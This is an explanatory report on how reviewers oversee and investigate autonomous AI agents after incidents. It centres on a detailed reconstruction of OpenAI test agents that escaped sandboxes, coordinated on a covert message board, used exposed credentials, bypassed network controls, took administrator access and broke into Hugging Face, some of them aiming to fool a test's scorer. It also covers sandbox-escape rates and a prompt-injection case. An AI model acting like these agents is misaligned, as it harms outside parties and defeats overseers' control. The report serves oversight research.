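# Overseeing Autonomous AI Agents After a Safety Incident: What Reviewers Can and Cannot Monitor

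## Agents, incidents and the people who review them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and left to carry out a task over many steps. It runs a command, reads the output and goes on to the next step until the task is finished or it needs something from a person, whereas a chatbot waits for the user after each answer. Companies use agents to write software, file expenses, handle customer records and probe computer systems for weaknesses. An agent doing this work can delete the wrong file or enter a system it should not. Someone then has to find out what happened, stop it if it is still happening, and decide whether agents of that kind may keep running.

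*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, in which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises its research, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring and investigation became urgent in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as OpenAI recounts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its Claude models had also entered outsiders' systems.

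### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four parts, which are a model, a harness, tools and an environment. Suppose an employee asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The model reads photographs of the receipts and identifies the amounts and vendors. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and permissions. It might require the employee to confirm each claim before the agent submits it. The expense system is a tool, and without it the agent could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach, so the same agent could do more damage on a company laptop than on a private phone.

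Permissions and credentials are easy to confuse. A permission is a rule about which actions an agent may take. Users of Anthropic's products, for example, can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that an agent reads a calendar freely but asks before it sends an invitation. These rules limit the agent only as far as the harness enforces them. A credential is a password, key or token that another system uses to recognise an account. It works for whoever holds it until it expires or somebody revokes it, so an agent that finds a stray credential can gain access that nobody meant to give it.

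The access people deliberately give agents has grown quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it now routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. Its engineers argue that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that every new capability and permission increases the damage a failure could do.

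### One harmless task, step by step

After an incident, a reviewer examines the agent's activity and judges what it means, working mostly from the transcript, the stored record of one run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a routine example from Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

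Before the user's request, the harness inserts text that describes the sandbox (a computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems), lists the folders the agent may write to, explains when the agent must ask before running a command, and gives the current folder. The model returns some reasoning, partly as a readable summary and partly in encrypted form, and a tool call, which is a single action for the harness to carry out. Here the action is to print the README. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the record and sends the whole record back to the model, which can then request another action. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and tells the user that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture. The user replies that the diagram is missing something, and the loop starts again.

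The agent's closing message is only a report, so a reviewer needs the tool calls and the changed files to see what the agent did. The sandbox covers the command tool that Codex supplies, but tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. The statement "the agent ran in a sandbox" may therefore be true for only some of its actions.

### Incidents, and causes that look alike

For oversight, an incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or break the limits set for it. Many official definitions are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.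 The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" similarly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, falls between these positions. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert monitoring, even if no harm results, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

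A case from UK AISI shows why the wider definition suits reviewers. The institute ran a cybersecurity test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked or broke. Under the OECD's wording, this is at most a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, but a reviewer who waited for damage would have missed the warning.

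The case also has two causes, a faulty test and an agent that overstepped, which is common. Three different failures can look the same from outside. If the expense agent sends a company file to a stranger's address, the operator may have entered the wrong address or granted far too much access. One of the receipts may have carried a hidden instruction to send the file, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent may have had a clear instruction to keep files inside the company and sent this one anyway because that got the claim through. To tell these failures apart, a reviewer needs the settings, the material the agent read, and its instructions and reasoning. The first failure calls for correcting the settings, the second for defending against the attacker, and the third for retraining or withdrawing the model.

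Even a clear case of manipulation rarely has a single cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into system factors (training, standing instructions, harness code), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encounters) and cognitive errors (faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts). In their example, a prompt injection leads an agent to send private data to a third party. The malicious web page is a contextual factor, but weak screening of inputs is a system factor, and different people must fix them.

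Whether an agent knowingly exceeded its task is the hardest thing to establish, because nobody can directly observe what a model knows. But a reviewer can establish that the transcript contained evidence of a limit, that the model acknowledged it in its written reasoning, and that the agent went ahead. OpenAI found such a case in its training records. An agent tasked with recreating a software package obtained the original through a flaw in the testing system and copied it. In its reasoning, the agent questioned whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

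Anthropic's own diagnosis shows how hard it is to separate the causes of an incident. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the break-ins mainly to operational failure, because the prompts had ruled out internet access but a misconfiguration had left it open. About six weeks later, after a longer study, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It regretted having relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The misconfiguration still explains how the models reached the internet, but it does not settle whether they should have continued once they had access.

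### Oversight and the power to intervene

Finding the cause of an incident takes observation and judgement. Stopping the agent is a separate capacity, and an organisation can have either one without the other. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation, such as a sandbox or a shutdown procedure. They use "oversight" for policy and governance, or for what is done after the event. Oversight requires the ability to detect failures, and it prevents harm only when it triggers some form of control, so an alarm that nobody can act on is oversight of a sort but prevents no harm.

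*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four had none despite running autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so a reviewer who mildly suspects one agent is likely to wait.

Reviewers who see a problem must also decide whether to stop the agents, and they can decide wrongly even when everything else works. Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff, who traced it to agents and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

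### Four deployment arrangements

Who runs an agent affects who can see its activity and who can stop it. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use. One organisation may be both.

| Arrangement | Who runs the agent | Who can see its activity | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's internal agents | The developer | The developer | The developer |
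| A product the developer hosts | The developer, on a user's behalf | The developer; the user sees what the product displays | The developer; the user, if the product has a stop control |
| A company's agent built on a developer's model | The company, often through another firm's platform | Each party sees a part | The company; the developer can cut off the model |
| An open-weight model someone runs alone | Whoever downloaded it | That person | That person |

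Internal agents can be harder to oversee than they look, even though one organisation holds everything, because no customer is there to complain and the agents' access can be very wide. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, works in a virtual computer that OpenAI runs and asks the user to approve sensitive steps such as a checkout.

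Oversight is more complicated when a company builds its agent on someone else's model, as most do. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they indexed relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Businesses can set up their own agents on HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, using models from OpenAI. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these agents, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour. Privacy terms can further restrict who sees an agent's activity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme from September 2026 that lets a business keep the activity logs in its own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems search them for serious misuse. The flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy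 a month earlier.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. As Manheim and Homewood note, the developer generally has no oversight once others deploy the model, and further training can remove the developer's built-in controls. Oversight then depends on the person running the model, and outsiders see only what the agent does to them.

### From record to accountability

Oversight after an incident involves several steps: a record of what the agent did, a flag that something looks wrong, a human judgement, an intervention, an investigation, and an account of who should have done what. Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients, checking identities and pulling credit histories. A full record would include every model call, reasoning step and tool call, which they consider impractically costly, and the data are held by several parties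 who do not share them. If a monitor, usually another AI model that reads agents' activity, flags the refusal of an applicant, a person must still decide whether the refusal was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of both lending and software. The bank may then have to suspend the agent, work out how many other applicants it treated the same way, and answer to them and to its regulator.

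Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But the organisations affected by an incident cannot be relied on to notice it. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

Losses at each stage of oversight multiply. Manheim and Homewood suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a rough measure. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of an agent's incidents and detects 80% of those, and staff repair half of what it detects. Then staff repair only 36% of all incidents (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36), although no single rate is very low. The measure counts trivial and grave incidents equally, but it shows why a better monitor alone may change little.

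### Incidents in tests, and agents at work

The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened in tests and research, with some safeguards switched off. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used neither its customer safeguards nor the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Anthropic's models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as did Claude Mythos 5 in a separate incident at the UK institute. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers there had deliberately given the model internet access. Testers switch safeguards off because they interfere with measuring what a model can do.

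The frequency of such behaviour in these evaluations therefore does not show how often customers would see it. OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation, and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. It also found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

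That is reassuring, but mostly for people who use those products as shipped. A company with its own harness, or someone running an open-weight model, may have nothing equivalent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 agents they studied. Similar behavior also occurs outside hacking exercises. In Anthropic's simulations of ordinary software and data work, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. The simulations were built to tempt the models, so these figures don't show how often this happens in real work, but they suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal.

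Human failings carry over more directly, since staff who misread an alert about a test can also misread one about a customer's agent. The test incidents are the best documented partly because the developers had kept the transcripts and could search them, whereas some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no data. So the scarcity of comparable accounts from customer deployments is weak evidence that such incidents don't happen there.

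## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: which signals appeared and who acted on them

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. They had been behaving in related ways since the spring, and people at OpenAI had noticed some of it. In August, OpenAI published a technical report reconstructing the events, often to the minute (times in UTC). The company was describing its own conduct, and it wrote much more about what the agents did than about how its staff interpreted it.

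### Notes in a package store

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes. Many agents need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, a package store hosted on its own network, instead of from the open internet. The agents' shared credential for this store also let them save files there, which other agents could read.

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on linked documents, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying for a long time, failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and happened to leave a file behind. Four days later an agent in another training run lacked a protein database file and posted a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board.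 The shared credential allowed agents to post without breaking in, and neither of the first two tasks involved hacking.

By 26 May agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, helped in part by information on the message board. OpenAI writes that around the same time an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of disallowed internet access. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, this was the first signal to reach a person. The company does not name the team or explain how its members interpreted what they saw, whom they told or whether they tried to stop anything. The activity continued, and by 17 June agents were holding two-way exchanges on a second Artifactory server.

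Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated run used Hugging Face credentials they had found exposed online to set up a repository and a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in, but its agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks earlier.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were getting out to the internet. Someone at OpenAI certainly knew, but OpenAI has not said what the team did next, so it is unclear whether anyone able to halt the runs had heard about it.

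### The alert of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents took administrator control of Artifactory. They were running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. The next day a security tool alerted OpenAI to a sweep of its internal research network. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

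The investigators had found the source, the board and the movement. They had apparently not found the administrator access, since OpenAI mentions evidence of it only in connection with the next investigation, eight days later. It is still not known why they let the run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, which is a fair criticism of how the report treats this decision.

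A test of hacking ability will set off security alarms, so a responder who traced an alarm to the test may have thought the test was working normally. Nothing had broken yet, and stopping an evaluation takes time and money. If this was the reasoning, it was poor, because the agents had assigned targets to attack and were supposed to work separately. Neither the message board nor the movement through OpenAI's own network was part of the exercise.

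### A repair and a restart

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and by 19:50 that day responders had opened a security incident. OpenAI does not account for the time in between. This time the responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and altered settings, and they recognised that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its contents for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials.

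A rebuilt Artifactory was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after the incident officially began. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, fixed the weakness the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect.

The response repaired the service quickly and competently, but its leaders did not know that the message board existed, or why it mattered that agents were talking to one another. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it about 40 days earlier. When cybersecurity evaluations restarted on 7 July, whoever approved the restart had some reason to think that Artifactory was sound again, but much less information about the agents.

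At 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt store came up, agents regained internet access by another route. By that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI notes that the model behind these agents had gone through training while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. Deleting the first board did not change the model, which may well have learned to look for such boards.

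### One break-in, seen from two companies

On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from connecting to the internet, and the agent bypassed them. OpenAI does not mention any alert from this. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The first breach of Hugging Face's own systems came at 04:38 on 11 July, when one of its servers returned internal credentials to an agent. By 13 July the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

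Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to separate security signals from everyday noise. Several signals taken together pointed to an intrusion. The company closed the way in, replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but did not know which model was involved.

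Hugging Face also promised to page a responder within minutes of a serious alert on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. OpenAI's three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also fell on weekends. Neither company has blamed low weekend staffing, so the timing may be a coincidence.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, counts OpenAI's ignorance of the breach among the main findings and judges its monitoring inadequate.

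At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were by then working their way into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The alert eventually led OpenAI to discover what had happened, although at the time nobody had reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face. At 14:43, during the investigation, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the same security tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

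The two companies' investigations were connected almost by accident. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI realised from this reply that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face added that it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own inquiry.

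OpenAI first disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, writing that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the 19 July alert, but readers could take it to mean that OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face by itself. The post did not mention the signals of May and June, which OpenAI disclosed in August.

The same difficulty could arise with a customer's agent. The victim of an intrusion would not know whose agent was responsible, and the operator, who has the transcripts, would not know that there was a victim. OpenAI and Hugging Face had security teams, detailed logs and an existing business relationship, yet they still took four days after the public disclosure to compare their findings.

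### How long the signals waited

OpenAI's timestamps allow the delays to be worked out. "First breach" means the server's release of credentials on 11 July.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the board, 12 May | Internal team sees the board, about 26 May | About 14 days |
| Internal team sees the board, about 26 May | First breach | About 46 days |
| Network alert, 27 June | First breach | 14 days |
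| Security incident opened, 5 July | First breach | 5 days 9 hours |
| Evaluations restart, 7 July | First breach | 4 days |
| First breach | OpenAI's next alert, 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | 4 days |
| Alert, 19 July | Responders begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Human reviewers had a realistic chance of handling only the early signals. The June alert came early enough that even a committee that met once a week could have considered it before anything happened to Hugging Face. Once the agents were running commands there, they took less than 13 hours to go from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A warning during an attack calls for a response within minutes, and few organisations can count on people to respond that quickly overnight.

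### Why the warnings did not work

Part of the trouble was that these evaluations lacked the chain-of-thought monitors that already covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI says its present system would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. The alerts that did go off came from tools that monitor networks, services and accounts. These tools can detect unusual traffic or a failed service, but they give little indication of what the agents are trying to do, so each alert looked like an infrastructure problem.

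Singh (2026) writes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that a researcher reading a transcript sees strange model behaviour, a security system detects suspicious credential use, and an infrastructure operator finds a service misbehaving. Each of these partial views suggests a different remedy.

On 27 June, though, the alert worked. The responders traced it to the agents and then misjudged it, so missing monitors cannot explain what happened. This episode best supports the reading in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS. Nobody can say whether a better monitor would have helped. It might have given the same staff one more alert to dismiss, or it might have shown them the agents' plans in the agents' own words, which are harder to mistake for ordinary test traffic.

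The restart on 7 July also went wrong because the leaders of the July response lacked facts that colleagues already had, so good judgement would not have been enough. OpenAI now accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, but its two accounts differ on how much blame this implies. The technical report says the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary OpenAI published the same day says they "should have".

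There is also evidence that management had heard about the gap in monitoring. According to a New York Times article, syndicated in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages, so the warning itself is well attested.

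If the account is right, executives knew the risk of the missing monitors and accepted it, which makes the on-call staff's decision in June harder to treat as an individual lapse. People who know that the schedule matters to their superiors will hesitate to stop a test. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*).

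Older complaints are weaker evidence because they tell us very little about how OpenAI monitored its agents. In *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, five people describe concerns that staff raised with OpenAI's leaders and board, beginning before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Staff feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's secrets. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors, which tells us something about OpenAI's priorities.

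### Why the agents did it, and who set the conditions

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a model that persisted over long stretches of work, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments.

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents also took part in the board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, and it allowed some of them far more than its customers can get.

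As for the messages, one agent recognised that an attack on Hugging Face lay outside its task and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. A few agents refused to join in, one of them writing that the activity was "clearly unethical". A refusal like that would have been an excellent warning, had a monitor been reading the agents' reasoning. (METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI asked to examine only 7 to 13 July, found that the agents chiefly wanted to learn how to fool the test's scorer, as Forlini reports.)

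All of this helps explain the agents' conduct, but "rare" is hard to accept. The same conditions had occurred together in May, in tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein file. In each case, the agent couldn't reach something it needed, kept trying, and had somewhere to leave a note. OpenAI admits that, in training at such a scale, unstable infrastructure and small misconfigurations make it difficult to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended. The severity of the result was rare. Dead links and missing files are routine in office work, so customers' agents will meet these conditions too, though usually with more safeguards in place.

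Singh objects to the idea of agents "going rogue" because it presents their autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions in which they acted. The objection is strong, since OpenAI created most of the conditions on its own list. It ran a benchmark whose creators had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. It set generous reasoning budgets and trained the main model for persistence and collaboration. Some training runs rewarded agents for getting results through systems they were not supposed to touch.

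Singh explains why the evaluations continued by drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Vaughan described how engineers came to accept technical problems by repeatedly judging the risk manageable, until earlier decisions to proceed became grounds for accepting further problems. The comparison fits the on-call decision in June reasonably well, but it fits the July restart less well because, on OpenAI's account, the people involved had not heard about the danger and so could not have grown used to it.

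The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI explains why the agents left their sandbox, and Singh explains why the company let them keep trying. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, holds both views. In remarks that 杨 relays, he blames both poor security and careless training that inclined the models towards such acts, and adds that other AI companies are not much better.

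The remedy depends on what is considered the main problem. If it is the agents' behaviour, OpenAI should train models to stop when a task is broken, as it says it is now doing. Singh would also require a safety team to weigh the findings of research and security staff before any restart. The team could refuse the restart and would have to record its reasons. On 7 July, such a team would have had the May observations and the June alert to consider.

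## What an agent's records contain, who holds them and what they miss

Whoever decides whether agents may restart has to work from records, and after the July break-in those records were in at least three places, each with evidence the others lacked. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and its own network logs, and Hugging Face had its server logs. Many of the agents' commands were in an online workspace at the cloud provider Modal that the agents had taken over from one of Modal's customers.

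### Five layers of evidence

A transcript opens with the agent's instructions, which show a reviewer the task and its limits. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that the prompts for the ExploitGym runs allowed only one specified way of attacking the target and warned that any other would count as a failure, so a vague assignment cannot explain the break-in.

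Text that an agent reads after its opening prompt can also influence what it does. On the message board, agents received assignments from other agents, and METR thinks they may have treated these as instructions. Of 30 runs that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. Reviewers therefore also need a record of what the agent read during the run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a standard format for agent records that would log the material that entered the model's input, rather than everything the agent could have looked up.

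The chain of thought can show why an agent did something, or at least what it gave as its reason. Hugging Face didn't have the chain of thought and believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to the company's timeline as Schneier quotes it. METR had the raw reasoning and used an AI model to label 100 runs that joined the attack. In 97, the agent showed an interest in how the test's scorer worked. This was the main aim in about 60% of runs, while in roughly 30% the agent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR had no time to check the labels closely. Reviewers could hardly have used server logs to distinguish the two aims, since an agent might search the same private files for either. Written reasoning may misstate how a model reached its decision, but no other layer of records includes the options the model considered and rejected.

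Tool calls and their results show what an agent asked for and what came back. They are the most direct evidence of its conduct, but they don't cover anything that happens after the transcript ends. METR traced one message on the board to a small program that an agent had left running in the background. The program posted the message about three and a half hours after the agent's last recorded action. METR could not tell whether the transcript was incomplete or the program had kept running after the agent stopped.

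Records of tool calls also reveal little about permission. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a trace can list an agent's calls without showing which version of the policy allowed them. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 37 clearly described some record of activity, but only six made clear where a person or rule could halt the agent, and only two made clear how to recover from a mistake. These counts may miss controls that companies have but do not publish. If an agent deletes a customer's file with a tool it was free to use, the transcript shows the deletion but may not show whether anyone with authority had agreed to it.

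Identity logs show which account acted, and network logs show which machines exchanged traffic and when, but neither necessarily shows which agent was responsible. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so an entry under that credential could have come from any of them. Agents also created their own accounts, including 22 administrator accounts that responders removed on 20 July.

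The exact times in these logs are valuable because transcripts may lack them. The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those in the time available. METR estimated them by finding moments when an agent happened to see the time, then estimating when the steps in between occurred.

The last layer is the affected party's own logs, which record what happened to its systems but are weak evidence of who did it. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it could not tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or on an open-weight model with none. The affected party also cannot assume that the agents' own labels are accurate. One agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", as if it were a routine check.

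Hugging Face needed more than its own logs to reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions. While fighting off the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the Modal workspace. It rebuilt the actions from those logs and then matched them with its own logs. The reconstruction begins about 50 hours before the first breach, when there was no intrusion yet for Hugging Face's servers to log. A victim that wasn't lucky enough to retrieve the agents' logs would have had much less evidence to work with.

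### From records to causes

An agent can make cognitive errors at four points. For example, an agent adding subscription payments to a website might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation) or fail to grasp that subscribers pay repeatedly (understanding). It might also build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making) or write the code with no error handling (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe faults in what the agent does, without assuming that it has a human-like mind.

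| Suspected cause | Records that help to test it |
|---|---|
| System factors | Standing instructions, harness logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | The user's prompts, material the agent read, details of the tools and their state |
| Any of the three, including cognitive errors | Reasoning, responses and actions, times and identifiers, model version and settings, access to the model for a rerun |

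No record in this scheme is specific to cognitive errors, so a reviewer who suspects one has to rely on the general evidence in the last row. Losing the record of the agent's reasoning therefore hinders the investigation of these errors most. In 2025 researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. The public advisories describe the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from them whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had recognised it as foreign and complied anyway. Better separation of trusted and untrusted text might fix the first fault but not the second.

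*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, argues that without a trace of an agent's decisions, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the agent was manipulated or malfunctioned.

A rerun could settle some of these questions, but it requires the same model version and a similar environment. After the July incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed one way to find out why the model behaved as it did.

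The framework is less suited to incidents involving many agents. A message from another agent counts as information, and so as a contextual factor, but the reason for the message is in the other agent's transcript. A reviewer who collects every listed record for one agent may still be unable to explain the incident.

### Telling outsiders which agent they met

Something must connect the affected party's logs to the deployer's transcript. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers for this, alongside live monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Chan's summary, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, gives the example of a deployer that sends a bank a unique ID whenever its agent makes a transaction. If a payment later proves wrong, the bank can quote the ID and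 the deployer can look up the run.

Activity logs would record some of the agent's inputs and outputs, with separate logs for particular parts of the agent. Logs of memory and reasoning could help explain a malfunction, and logs of tool use could show how the agent had affected third parties. Chan argues for keeping these logs because people may recognise harmful behaviour only long after it happened.

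An identifier would have been very useful to Hugging Face between 16 and 20 July, but the agents' requests probably would not have carried one. A harness can attach an ID only to requests that pass through it, and the agents left OpenAI's network by an unintended route and used other people's credentials. Services could refuse requests without a valid ID, and Chan suggests that a bank might demand a digital signature. But services could then also block agents from unapproved deployers, which might leave users stuck with agents that serve them badly.

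Someone also has to follow up the identifier. Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory, which could have served as a crude identifier, but the companies did not connect their cases until OpenAI got in touch.

### Who holds each layer

Deployers can generally see everything an agent receives and produces, as Chan and colleagues note, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. The records in the four deployment arrangements are roughly as follows.

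| Layer | Developer's internal agents | Product the developer hosts | Company's agent on a developer's model | Open-weight model someone runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Developer | Developer; the user has their own prompts | Company; developer, while it keeps them | That person |
| Chain of thought | Developer | Developer; the user may see a summary | Developer, while it keeps it; the company may get only a summary | That person, if they save it |
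| Tool calls and results | Developer | Developer | Company; developer, where they pass through the model | That person, if they save them |
| Identity and network logs | Developer | Developer; any outside service the user connects | Company and its platform or cloud suppliers | That person; any cloud supplier they use |
| Affected party's logs | Affected party | Affected party | Affected party | Affected party |

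A company that builds on another firm's model may have a record of every tool call but be unable to read the model's reasoning. Customers can store Codex's encrypted reasoning, for example, but cannot read it. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, also limited how much raw reasoning METR could publish. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of it, but the published version could include only thirty, and METR had to paraphrase others.

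When people run a model on their own machines, they alone decide whether to keep logs. Some will not bother, as Chan observes, and people who intend harm cannot be relied on to record it. Cloud companies could watch for unusually large uses of computing power, but that would not detect a model running on a laptop. An agent with wide access to that laptop may also be able to edit the logs stored there. After an incident, a reviewer may be able to get only the affected party's records.

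### Privacy and deletion

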